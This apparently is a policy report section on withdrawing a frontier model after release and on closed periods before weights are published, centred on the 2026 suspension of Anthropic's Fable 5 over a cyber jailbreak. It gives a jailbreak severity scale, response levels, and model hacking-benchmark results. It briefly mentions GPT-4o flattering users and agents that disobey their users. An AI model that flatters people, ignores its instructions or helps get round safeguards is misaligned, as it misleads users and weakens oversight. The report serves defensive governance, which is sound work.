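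On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, then forced it to do so. The Eastern times in this table come from Axios, from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and from notices on IsDown (2026), a website that tracks outages.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
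| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| About 9:30 pm | Amazon's cloud service tells customers that it is revoking access in all regions |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
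| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

The Commerce Department's directive prohibited access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving a foreigner access to a technology counts as exporting it even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, though its other models stayed online.

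If Anthropic had had records of its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the directive and kept its American users connected. But that might not have satisfied the government. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal.

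#### The argument about the finding

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also asked eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, to reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, and all of them did. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its safeguards were blocking as a precaution.

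Anthropic had much to gain from that conclusion, but many independent security experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that any defender would ask. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which shows that a vulnerability is real, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

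The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. Its signatories objected that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers kept using others. They also asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026). Some of the letter's critics also objected to the order. One of them, security specialist Davi Ottenheimer, complained that some signatories were playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

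A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access itself. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the finding was. But if Anthropic had briefly paused access on Friday morning while it checked the report, it might have avoided a suspension that it could not lift itself.

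#### The repair

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work against a new one. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, had judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have since called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

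#### What customers lost

Customers went without Fable 5 for almost 19 days. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the evening of the order, but kept the other Claude models. Notion, which makes workplace software, removed it from users' personal agents and moved their custom agents to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists Notion's interruption as lasting 18 days and 19 hours. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), requests for Fable 5 failed at Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models.

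Security teams lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws. The directive would have caused problems even if Anthropic had been able to apply it only to foreigners. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could split teams of mixed nationality, slow repairs and push people into less visible workarounds. If only foreigners had lost access, Ines would have had to stop work on a flaw while a colleague who was not a foreigner carried on.

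Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the returned model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before.

### Triggers written in advance

A trigger is a finding that commits the developer to a particular action. Without a written trigger, people have to decide how serious a finding is while customers, investors or officials press them for an answer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published policies for handling severe risks by December 2025. These policies set out how a company will test its models and which safeguards it will use. A withdrawal plan also has to cover discoveries made after release,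 such as a successful attack that used the model, agents that ignore their instructions, a monitoring failure, or a jailbreak.

Each trigger should specify the evidence needed, the first action and a deadline. For example, a rule might require the developer to tighten the safeguards for all users within an hour if two employees independently reproduce a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on several kinds of system. Such a rule is easier to follow than a promise to respond appropriately to serious risks.

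A trigger for withdrawal works only if reports of the problem reach the developer. Most leading developers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 related to cybersecurity. Anybody can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, but the company does not pay for reports. It is also creating a team to monitor its most important reporting channels day and night.

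#### A severity score for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

| Part of the score | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts |
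| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One technique unlocks many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

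Anthropic illustrates the first part of the score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers something new. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score at or near CJS-0 for the same reason.

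Adding up the scores can hide a major danger. A technique might expose a serious flaw in widely used hospital software, but score zero for breadth because it works only once and zero for discoverability because a trusted researcher has kept it secret. The draft therefore lets assessors raise the calculated level but never lower it. They also need to repeat the assessment when circumstances change, since a secret jailbreak becomes more dangerous once somebody posts it online.

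The think tank CNAS proposed a different test in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), while the models were still offline. It would assess how many prompts the jailbreak works for, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agents' work, how dangerous the resulting answers are, and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. The bigger difference is that CAISI and the National Security Agency would do the judging, by reproducing each jailbreak and trying it on other companies' models. That seems better than leaving the score to the developer, which loses money if the jailbreak is rated "critical", although the developer will usually be able to start sooner.

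A score can act as a trigger only if each level leads to a response. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. CNAS suggests a range from repairing the safeguards, through limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public. A developer could combine the two proposals like this:

| Level | Illustrative response |
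|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the finding |
| CJS-1 | Repair the safeguards in the next regular update |
| CJS-2 | Block the technique within days and search the logs for earlier use |
| CJS-3 | Within hours, limit the affected abilities to verified users |
| CJS-4 | Suspend the model for everyone unless a narrower step would clearly stop the harm |

### A person with authority to act

Somebody must be able to order a suspension at any hour without first calling a meeting. The directive reached Anthropic early on a Friday evening, and attacks can also happen outside office hours. The developer should name a duty officer and a deputy and give them the technical means to shut off the model. Neither person's bonus should depend on sales. Senior managers can reverse the decision later.

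How readily the officer should act depends on how quickly the developer can undo a mistake. Suppose she receives a report that an hour's investigation will settle. Each hour of needless suspension costs 1 unit, and each hour of delay in a real emergency costs 50. If p is the chance that the emergency is real, she should suspend the model during the investigation when

50p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is above about 2 percent. But if it would take 19 days to bring the model back, a false alarm would cost 456 units, and she should suspend it first only if p is above 90 percent. A developer that wants its staff to act on early warnings therefore also needs a quick way to restore access.

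The same calculation may explain some of Anthropic's reluctance that Friday. If the company expected the government to make it hard to restore access, even a voluntary pause could have looked damaging.

### Partial or total withdrawal

A host can cut off a user, a customer or a whole tier. It can also leave everyone connected and block only the dangerous ability, or withdraw only the latest version. OpenAI withdrew the latest version of its model GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update made it flatter users excessively. The company began restoring the previous version three days after the update.

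A partial withdrawal is best if the developer can identify everyone involved and be fairly sure the danger is limited to them. A few weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to remove a telecommunications company from the Mythos programme because officials suspected it of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic complied quickly. Anthropic had a list of participating organisations, so it knew which access to end.

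The June directive divided users by nationality, which Anthropic had not recorded. The list of Glasswing partners could not solve this problem even for Mythos 5, because an American company may employ people from 40 countries. On 26 June the government relented and allowed access for selected American organisations, which Anthropic could separate from the rest.

Developers need not collect every user's nationality. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a stolen database of their passports would put them in serious danger. A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed records for the tiers with the fewest safeguards and accept that an unusual order may require shutting down the public version completely. A total shutdown is also the right choice when a severe jailbreak is already public and works from any account, because closing accounts one by one would be too slow.

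### Notice and a fallback model

How much notice to give depends on the reason for the withdrawal. If the developer is retiring an old model, customers may need months to test a replacement. If attackers are using the model, a warning gives them time to collect more answers, so the developer should announce the shutdown only when it takes effect.

The announcement should identify the affected models, state which ones still work and tell customers where to find updates. It should give the reason without explaining how to repeat a jailbreak. Anthropic's statement did most of this, though the company could say little about the government's concern because the directive gave no details.

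A fallback model lets customers keep working, but it can mislead them if nobody announces the switch. If a weaker model reports no problems in a piece of billing code, Ines might assume the code is safe. An automatic switch is probably fine for summarising meetings, but for security work an error message may be better than an answer from a model she hasn't tested.

The provider can let customers choose in advance whether to switch to a replacement model or stop, and can label each answer with the model that produced it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the suspension by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises customers to check whether their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allow the replacement, and to record when access ended and which model took over.

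The fallback needs enough computers for the extra traffic. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm on the night of the suspension, just over an hour after Anthropic's announcement. This may be a coincidence, because the model also had errors on Monday. But thousands of customers may switch within minutes, so a provider should rehearse moving the withdrawn model's hardware to the fallback.

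### Instructions to resellers

Cloud companies that sell the model have to act too, and each should receive the same instruction at the same time. The instruction needs to cover every region and every name under which the company sells the model, because a customer's software might request "the latest Claude model" and reach the withdrawn one without naming it. It also needs to include a deadline and a request for written confirmation.

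On 12 June, Amazon's cloud service told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records this notice 36 minutes after its copy of Anthropic's own notice. A harmful program could send thousands of requests in that time, so the developer should begin alerting resellers before it publishes its announcement.

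After the deadline, the developer can use ordinary customer accounts to check that requests to each reseller fail. The resellers' customers may offer the model to others through their own products, as GitHub, Notion and Netlify did, so the developer also needs each reseller to tell its customers about the withdrawal. Cutting off the reseller's service stops these products from reaching the model, but their makers still need to explain the failure to their users and arrange a replacement.

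### Running agents

Suppose Ines has asked an agent to repair the same kind of mistake in 70 files of billing code, and the developer withdraws the model after the agent has finished 30. The repaired files may no longer work with the others, which would leave the software worse than before. A second model could continue, but only if it had a record of the first model's changes and planned next steps.

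Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, recommends saving checkpoints, records of an agent's progress that let it resume after an interruption. It also suggests breaking long jobs into parts that someone can repeat separately. With a checkpoint after every file, Ines could discard the unfinished work or hand the remaining 40 files to another model.

If the reason for the withdrawal allows, the developer can give agents a few minutes to finish their current step and save their work, while refusing new tasks. It should not give this grace period to an agent that is attacking something or disobeying its user, or to any agent if a legal order takes effect immediately.

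Switching off a model doesn't undo what its agents have already started. An agent's software often runs on the customer's machines, where it may have launched other programs or scheduled jobs for later. It may also hold passwords. Without a model the agent can't choose new actions, but everything it launched keeps running. Ines would need to stop those programs, replace the passwords and test the half-repaired code before any hospital received it.

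Notion's method of moving agents to Opus 4.8 avoids a sudden stop, but it gives a less capable model the same permissions and instructions. That is acceptable for an agent that drafts reports. An agent that can delete records or send payments should pause until a person approves the new model.

### Conditions for restoring access

When a developer suspends a model, it should write down the conditions for restoring it, who will check them, and by when. In June 2026 the two sides began without an agreed standard. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. The talks had stalled by the Tuesday after the order. Agency heads approved the changes one by one over the following two weeks.

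A workable condition is a test that the model can pass. For example, outside testers might choose a new set of variations on the jailbreak after the repair, and the developer would have to block 99 percent of them while flagging no more than a stated share of harmless requests. Without the limit on flagging, a developer could pass by refusing nearly every request.

Even with a good block rate, a persistent user may get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer should also show that it notices accounts with many blocked requests and stops them. The harm from a missed request depends on what the model reveals. Anthropic says that in the few cases its new classifier misses, the model's information isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

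Access can return in steps, as it did in June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for a set of American organisations. Fable 5 followed on Anthropic's own services, and somewhat later for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Starting with a small group gives the developer a chance to find mistakes in the repair before everyone depends on it again.

### The return of GPT-4o

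Customers who miss a model will ask for it back whether or not the developer has fixed anything. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without advance notice, removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT. Many users had come to rely on GPT-4o, and some had grown attached to its warm and agreeable manner. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

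OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so reversing the decision broke no safety rule. But critics had long considered the model too inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear, and its agreeable manner was part of what users missed. The number of complaints was a good measure of how much people liked GPT-4o, but not of whether it was good for them.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Blockchain News suggests that criticism of the model's flattery counted against it. This time OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most people had already moved to newer models, which made the second withdrawal much easier than the first.

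A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons will face the same pressure, and giving in will have worse consequences. It can reduce the pressure by offering a good fallback and telling people what has to happen before the model returns. It still has to read the complaints, because some contain evidence. The security experts who objected to the Fable 5 order made claims about the jailbreak that testers could check, and the people deciding whether to restore access needed to hear them.

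### Legal powers to order a withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, which had already applied for a year. It can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Under *Article 93* of the Act (European Commission, 2026), it may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

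Restricting a model limits who can get it. Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system stops it from reaching new customers, while recalling it takes it back from existing customers or disables it. The terms presumably mean much the same for models, so Anthropic's action in June would count as a recall under European law.

Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

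The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It keeps its formal powers for cases the talks don't settle. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects requests to withdraw or recall a model only in serious cases, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also treats them as the most extreme measure. This procedure suits a dispute about weak testing or missing safeguards, but if attackers are already using a jailbreak, the developer's duty officer would have to act long before such talks could finish.

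The American order had no comparable procedure behind it. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known US use of export controls on a particular leading AI model for national security reasons. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it used powers not designed for publicly available systems accessed through an API. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

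A developer should decide in advance who will receive such an order and who will judge what it requires. A European order might apply only to customers in the EU, which is another reason to record users' countries. If the developer thinks an order is unlawful, it can comply first and challenge it in court afterwards, because it can turn a hosted model back on if it wins. Refusing would have been riskier for Anthropic than complying, since Lutnick threatened criminal as well as civil penalties in his letter.

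## Setting the length of a closed period before open release

A withdrawal plan is no use once the weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them has to test and repair the model during the closed period. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages. The developers of three large Chinese models planned closed periods of ten days to about three and a half weeks in the summer of 2026. Whether that is long enough depends on what the developer wants to do in that time.

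### How long each task takes

Outside testing takes one to several weeks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the open-weight model 22 days earlier (CAISI, 2026). British and American testers produced a partial assessment of Kimi K3 in seven days.

Hardening a model, or strengthening its safeguards, can be just as quick. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train the new classifier for Fable 5 and get the government's approval. But people who download the weights can leave out the classifier and remove any trained refusals by fine-tuning, so hardening protects the hosted model more than the published one. If the developer changes the weights, testers have to repeat at least some of their work.

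Repairing other people's software takes longer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reports an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Users then have to install the patch. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. Some groups allow less time. According to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, people may keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days after reporting it to that group of lists.

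Ines may have to wait for several other people. If the flaw is in an open-source library that her firm's billing software uses, volunteers first have to write the patch. Her firm then has to build the patch into a new version, and each hospital has to install that version.

The developer also needs a few days between the last test result and publication, so that somebody can read the result and cancel.

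Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the longest sequence of dependent tasks sets the length. Suppose a developer's partners spend two weeks using the model to look for software flaws, programmers take two weeks to write patches, and users get 45 days to install them. That takes 73 days, and a 22-day outside assessment can happen during that time. A model that can't find serious new flaws needs only the assessment and a decision, which might take a month.

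### The closed periods of summer 2026

| Model | First hosted | Weights published | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | Preparing the software that runs the model |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 19 July as a preview, 3 August for developers worldwide | 13 August | 25 days from the preview, 10 from the wider launch | None in the launch announcement |
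| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | Planned for about 28 August, and since published | About 14 days | Safety testing and stronger safeguards |

Only Z.ai gave safety as the reason for its delay. The team behind vLLM, a free program that many organisations use to run language models, proposed Moonshot's delay. Kimi K3's design required large changes to the program, and the team wanted time to make them after Moonshot finished its own launch (vLLM, 2026). Selected partners tried the new software before publication, with approval from both sides. When the weights came out, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that the program could already run them.

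Alibaba's closed period is harder to measure. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) dates the preview to 19 July, when only customers of certain Alibaba services could use the model. On 3 August Alibaba (2026) opened it to developers worldwide and scheduled the weights for the following week. They were released on 13 August, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026). Customers with preview access could have had 25 days with the model before the weights were released, while other developers had ten.

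A year earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 for safety reasons. A newsletter by Vector Engineering Lab quotes the company as wanting "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". The public could not yet use a hosted version, so this was not a closed period in the same sense. OpenAI gave no new date at the time, and published the weights in early August.

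### What testers found in Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the model's weights. It covers only hacking ability and relies on two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Testers give the model a flaw and record how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, but the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

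In the second test, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test.

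The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders, attackers were not penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody gives it initial access and tells it to.

The small number of attempts also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model fails all 41 independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, its true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. How Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run. A developer that wants a better answer in the same week should give testers suitable access before the public launch.

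The assessment did not visibly change the release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page still running two days before publication, set the date at 27 July with no conditions. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirms that Moonshot met that date. The results might not have justified stopping the release anyway, since Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models. But Moonshot had not announced what result would stop it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a worse one would have done so.

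### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and only trained it further. According to the model's information page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), its hacking ability grew faster during this training than Z.ai had expected.

Some of that growth was intentional. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model improved more at turning flaws into attacks. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 such tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this improvement as a side effect of training that reinforced whatever behaviour earned rewards.

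Both figures come from Z.ai's own tests, but they show that testers who examine a model before publication only as its developer hosts it may miss what other people can turn it into. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could also have trained them further.

Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks testing the model and strengthening its controls. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Selected partners would get access first and others later. The journalists Baptista and Chen compare this approach to Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told them he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

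Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during those weeks. Axios describes access for selected security partners in controlled environments, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and prices for using the model through Z.ai's API. Perhaps ordinary customers used a version with more safeguards. Who had access affects how much the developer could learn, because a few security firms would notice different problems than thousands of paying customers would.

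Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while people were still waiting for the full model. Many users had already tried Flash under another name, Ox Alpha. If a closed period covers only the largest model in a family, the developer should check that the smaller ones lack the ability it is worried about.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in response to the launch that open-weight models with nearly the best hacking skills would significantly accelerate the threat. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai itself acknowledged that publishing the model would mean losing control over how people changed and used it.

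Z.ai published the weights, and the model's Hugging Face page has since recorded 410,074 downloads in one month. The page lists many benchmark scores but no results from the two weeks of safety testing. When Z.ai promised to release the weights two weeks after launch, much of that testing was still to be done, and neither Axios nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions a result that would have stopped the release. The delay gave Z.ai time to find problems before the release, but the public record doesn't show that it was prepared to cancel it.

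### How long repairs would take

On launch day, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of security flaws found with its GLM models. The ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Four days later, 53 flaws were listed as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, with their details still secret, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Of the total, 1,097 were critical or high in severity.

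Outside groups had submitted most of the ledger's entries, including 1,364 from the company Clouditera Security and 325 from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, so the ledger does not show what GLM-5.3 could find by itself. Researchers often tell a program's maintainers about a flaw months before they tell the public, so someone may already be repairing a flaw that is under embargo, but noze gives no figure for repairs.

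Anthropic has published more about what happened to the flaws its models found. By May, Glasswing's partners had found 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Cloudflare found 2,000, of which 400 were serious. Anthropic did not say in its May report how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired.

Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It counts a flaw as "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, so its figures are not comparable with Z.ai's 53. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

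| Anthropic's open-source scans | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, 23.4 weeks apart, maintainers patched 532 flaws:

532 ÷ 23.4 ≈ 22.7 patches a week

By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At the same rate, repairing them would take

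4,458 ÷ 22.7 ≈ 196 weeks

or almost four years. Meanwhile Anthropic was reporting about 149 new flaws a week, more than six times as many as maintainers were patching. Its models had also produced nearly 38,000 possible flaws in total, most of which no outside expert had yet checked.

Companies can repair their own code much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that businesses using its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. The next table shows how long it would take to clear the known flaws at each rate.

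| Flaws to repair | Weeks at 22.7 a week | Weeks at 700 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unpatched open-source reports (4,458) | 196 | 6.4 |
| Z.ai's whole ledger (2,436) | 107 | 3.5 |
| Z.ai's critical and high-severity flaws (1,097) | 48 | 1.6 |

These are rough estimates. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and 3,225 of its reports went out without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers may also reasonably ignore minor flaws. The rate for businesses comes from many companies working at once, on flaws that may have been easier to patch. But even if open-source maintainers were patching at three times the counted rate, they would need 65 weeks to patch the 4,458 flaws.

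The usual 90 days don't seem to be enough for most of these flaws. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of them more than five months later. The two-week average from May is much more encouraging, but it probably covers only flaws that already had patches.

At the open-source rate, maintainers can patch about 45 flaws in a 14-day closed period. Staying closed until they had patched everything would be unrealistic, particularly since Anthropic expected in June that many competitors would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. A developer can instead pick out the flaws that could do the most damage and stay closed until those are patched. Patching 200 flaws would take about nine weeks at the open-source rate, and perhaps less if the developer paid people to help.

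More bug reports would not speed this up. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, also describes procedures that can barely cope with the number of reports arriving. Z.ai offered to scan maintainers' software, but a maintainer who already has hundreds of reports to read would benefit more from help with writing and checking patches. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches.

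### Writing exit conditions

An exit condition is a result the developer must obtain before ending the closed period. It must specify a test, a threshold, a named person who decides, and a result that would stop publication. The promise "We will publish after further safety testing" specifies only a test, so a developer could keep it by running a test and ignoring the result.

Ines's developer published its model's weights in September and regretted it in October. Before the closed period began, it could have written conditions like these:

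| Question | Test | Result that stops publication |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model carry out a whole attack? | Outside testers fine-tune it to remove its refusals, then run it 50 times on a simulated company network | It completes the attack more than five times |
| Can it turn flaws into working attacks? | The same testers give it 40 recent browser flaws | It takes over the target in more than two cases |
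| Have defenders repaired the worst flaws it found? | The developer checks a fixed list of 200 flaws in widely used software | Fewer than 180 have had a patch available for 45 days |

The thresholds are illustrative, and a developer should set its own before it sees any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose thresholds that the model has already met. It should also record why it chose each threshold, so that people who disagree about the acceptable risk can debate it before anyone has a stake in a launch.

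The number of attempts matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the developer will accept a model that completes the attack no more than one time in ten. If testers make only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent has a 15 percent chance of passing. With 50 attempts and a limit of five successes, its chance of passing is below 0.1 percent. The larger test is also less likely to reject an acceptable model. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail the ten-attempt test about 9 percent of the time, but the 50-attempt test only about 4 percent of the time.

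The repair condition covers a fixed list of flaws. If it covered every flaw, it might never be met, because the model would keep finding new ones. The developer would then either keep the model closed for years or abandon the condition. A fixed list also lets everyone see how much work is left.

For each release, the developer should name one person who can refuse to publish, such as the head of safety testing. The board might be able to overrule that person, but only in writing and with public reasons. Outside testers should send their results directly to the decision-maker and be free to publish a summary whatever the decision.

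The conditions also have to cover missing results. Tests run late, computers fail, and a hosting arrangement may prevent testers from running everything they planned, as happened with Kimi K3. If the developer publishes whenever nobody has found a problem by the deadline, slow testing makes release more likely. It is safer to keep the weights closed until the results arrive.

If the model fails a test, the developer can retrain it and test it again, continue to offer it through an API, or publish a smaller model that passes.

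### Fixed dates and conditions

A developer that announces a fixed publication date puts pressure on itself to ignore bad news. Customers and partners make plans around the date, and journalists will ask about any delay. Moonshot's countdown page had 230 people waiting for a notification two days before Kimi K3's release. Tying release to an open-ended condition instead of a date avoids this pressure, but people outside the developer then don't know when to expect the model.

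The vLLM team makes a good practical case for predictable dates. A developer finishing a model is also preparing products, documentation and safety work, and its schedule keeps moving. If the weights and the free software for running them must come out on launch day, the people writing that software have to follow every change. A separate date gives them a finished model to work on and the public a "bounded expectation". The team would like other developers to do the same.

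Defenders benefit from predictable dates too. If Ines's firm knows that the weights will be released no earlier than 15 September, it can finish its repairs first and ask hospitals to install them by the 14th. Testing institutes can reserve staff and computers. A date also makes it harder for a developer to cite safety as its reason for keeping a model closed indefinitely when the real reason is that it earns more from selling access.

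This schedule can conflict with hardening, because software engineers need a model that no longer changes, but testers may find a problem that the developer can fix only by changing the model. The developer should do most of its own testing before it gives the engineers a final version, and leave them enough time to check a replacement. Partners who try out the software may also need copies of the weights. Each copy makes a leak before the decision more likely, so only a few partners should get one until the model has passed.

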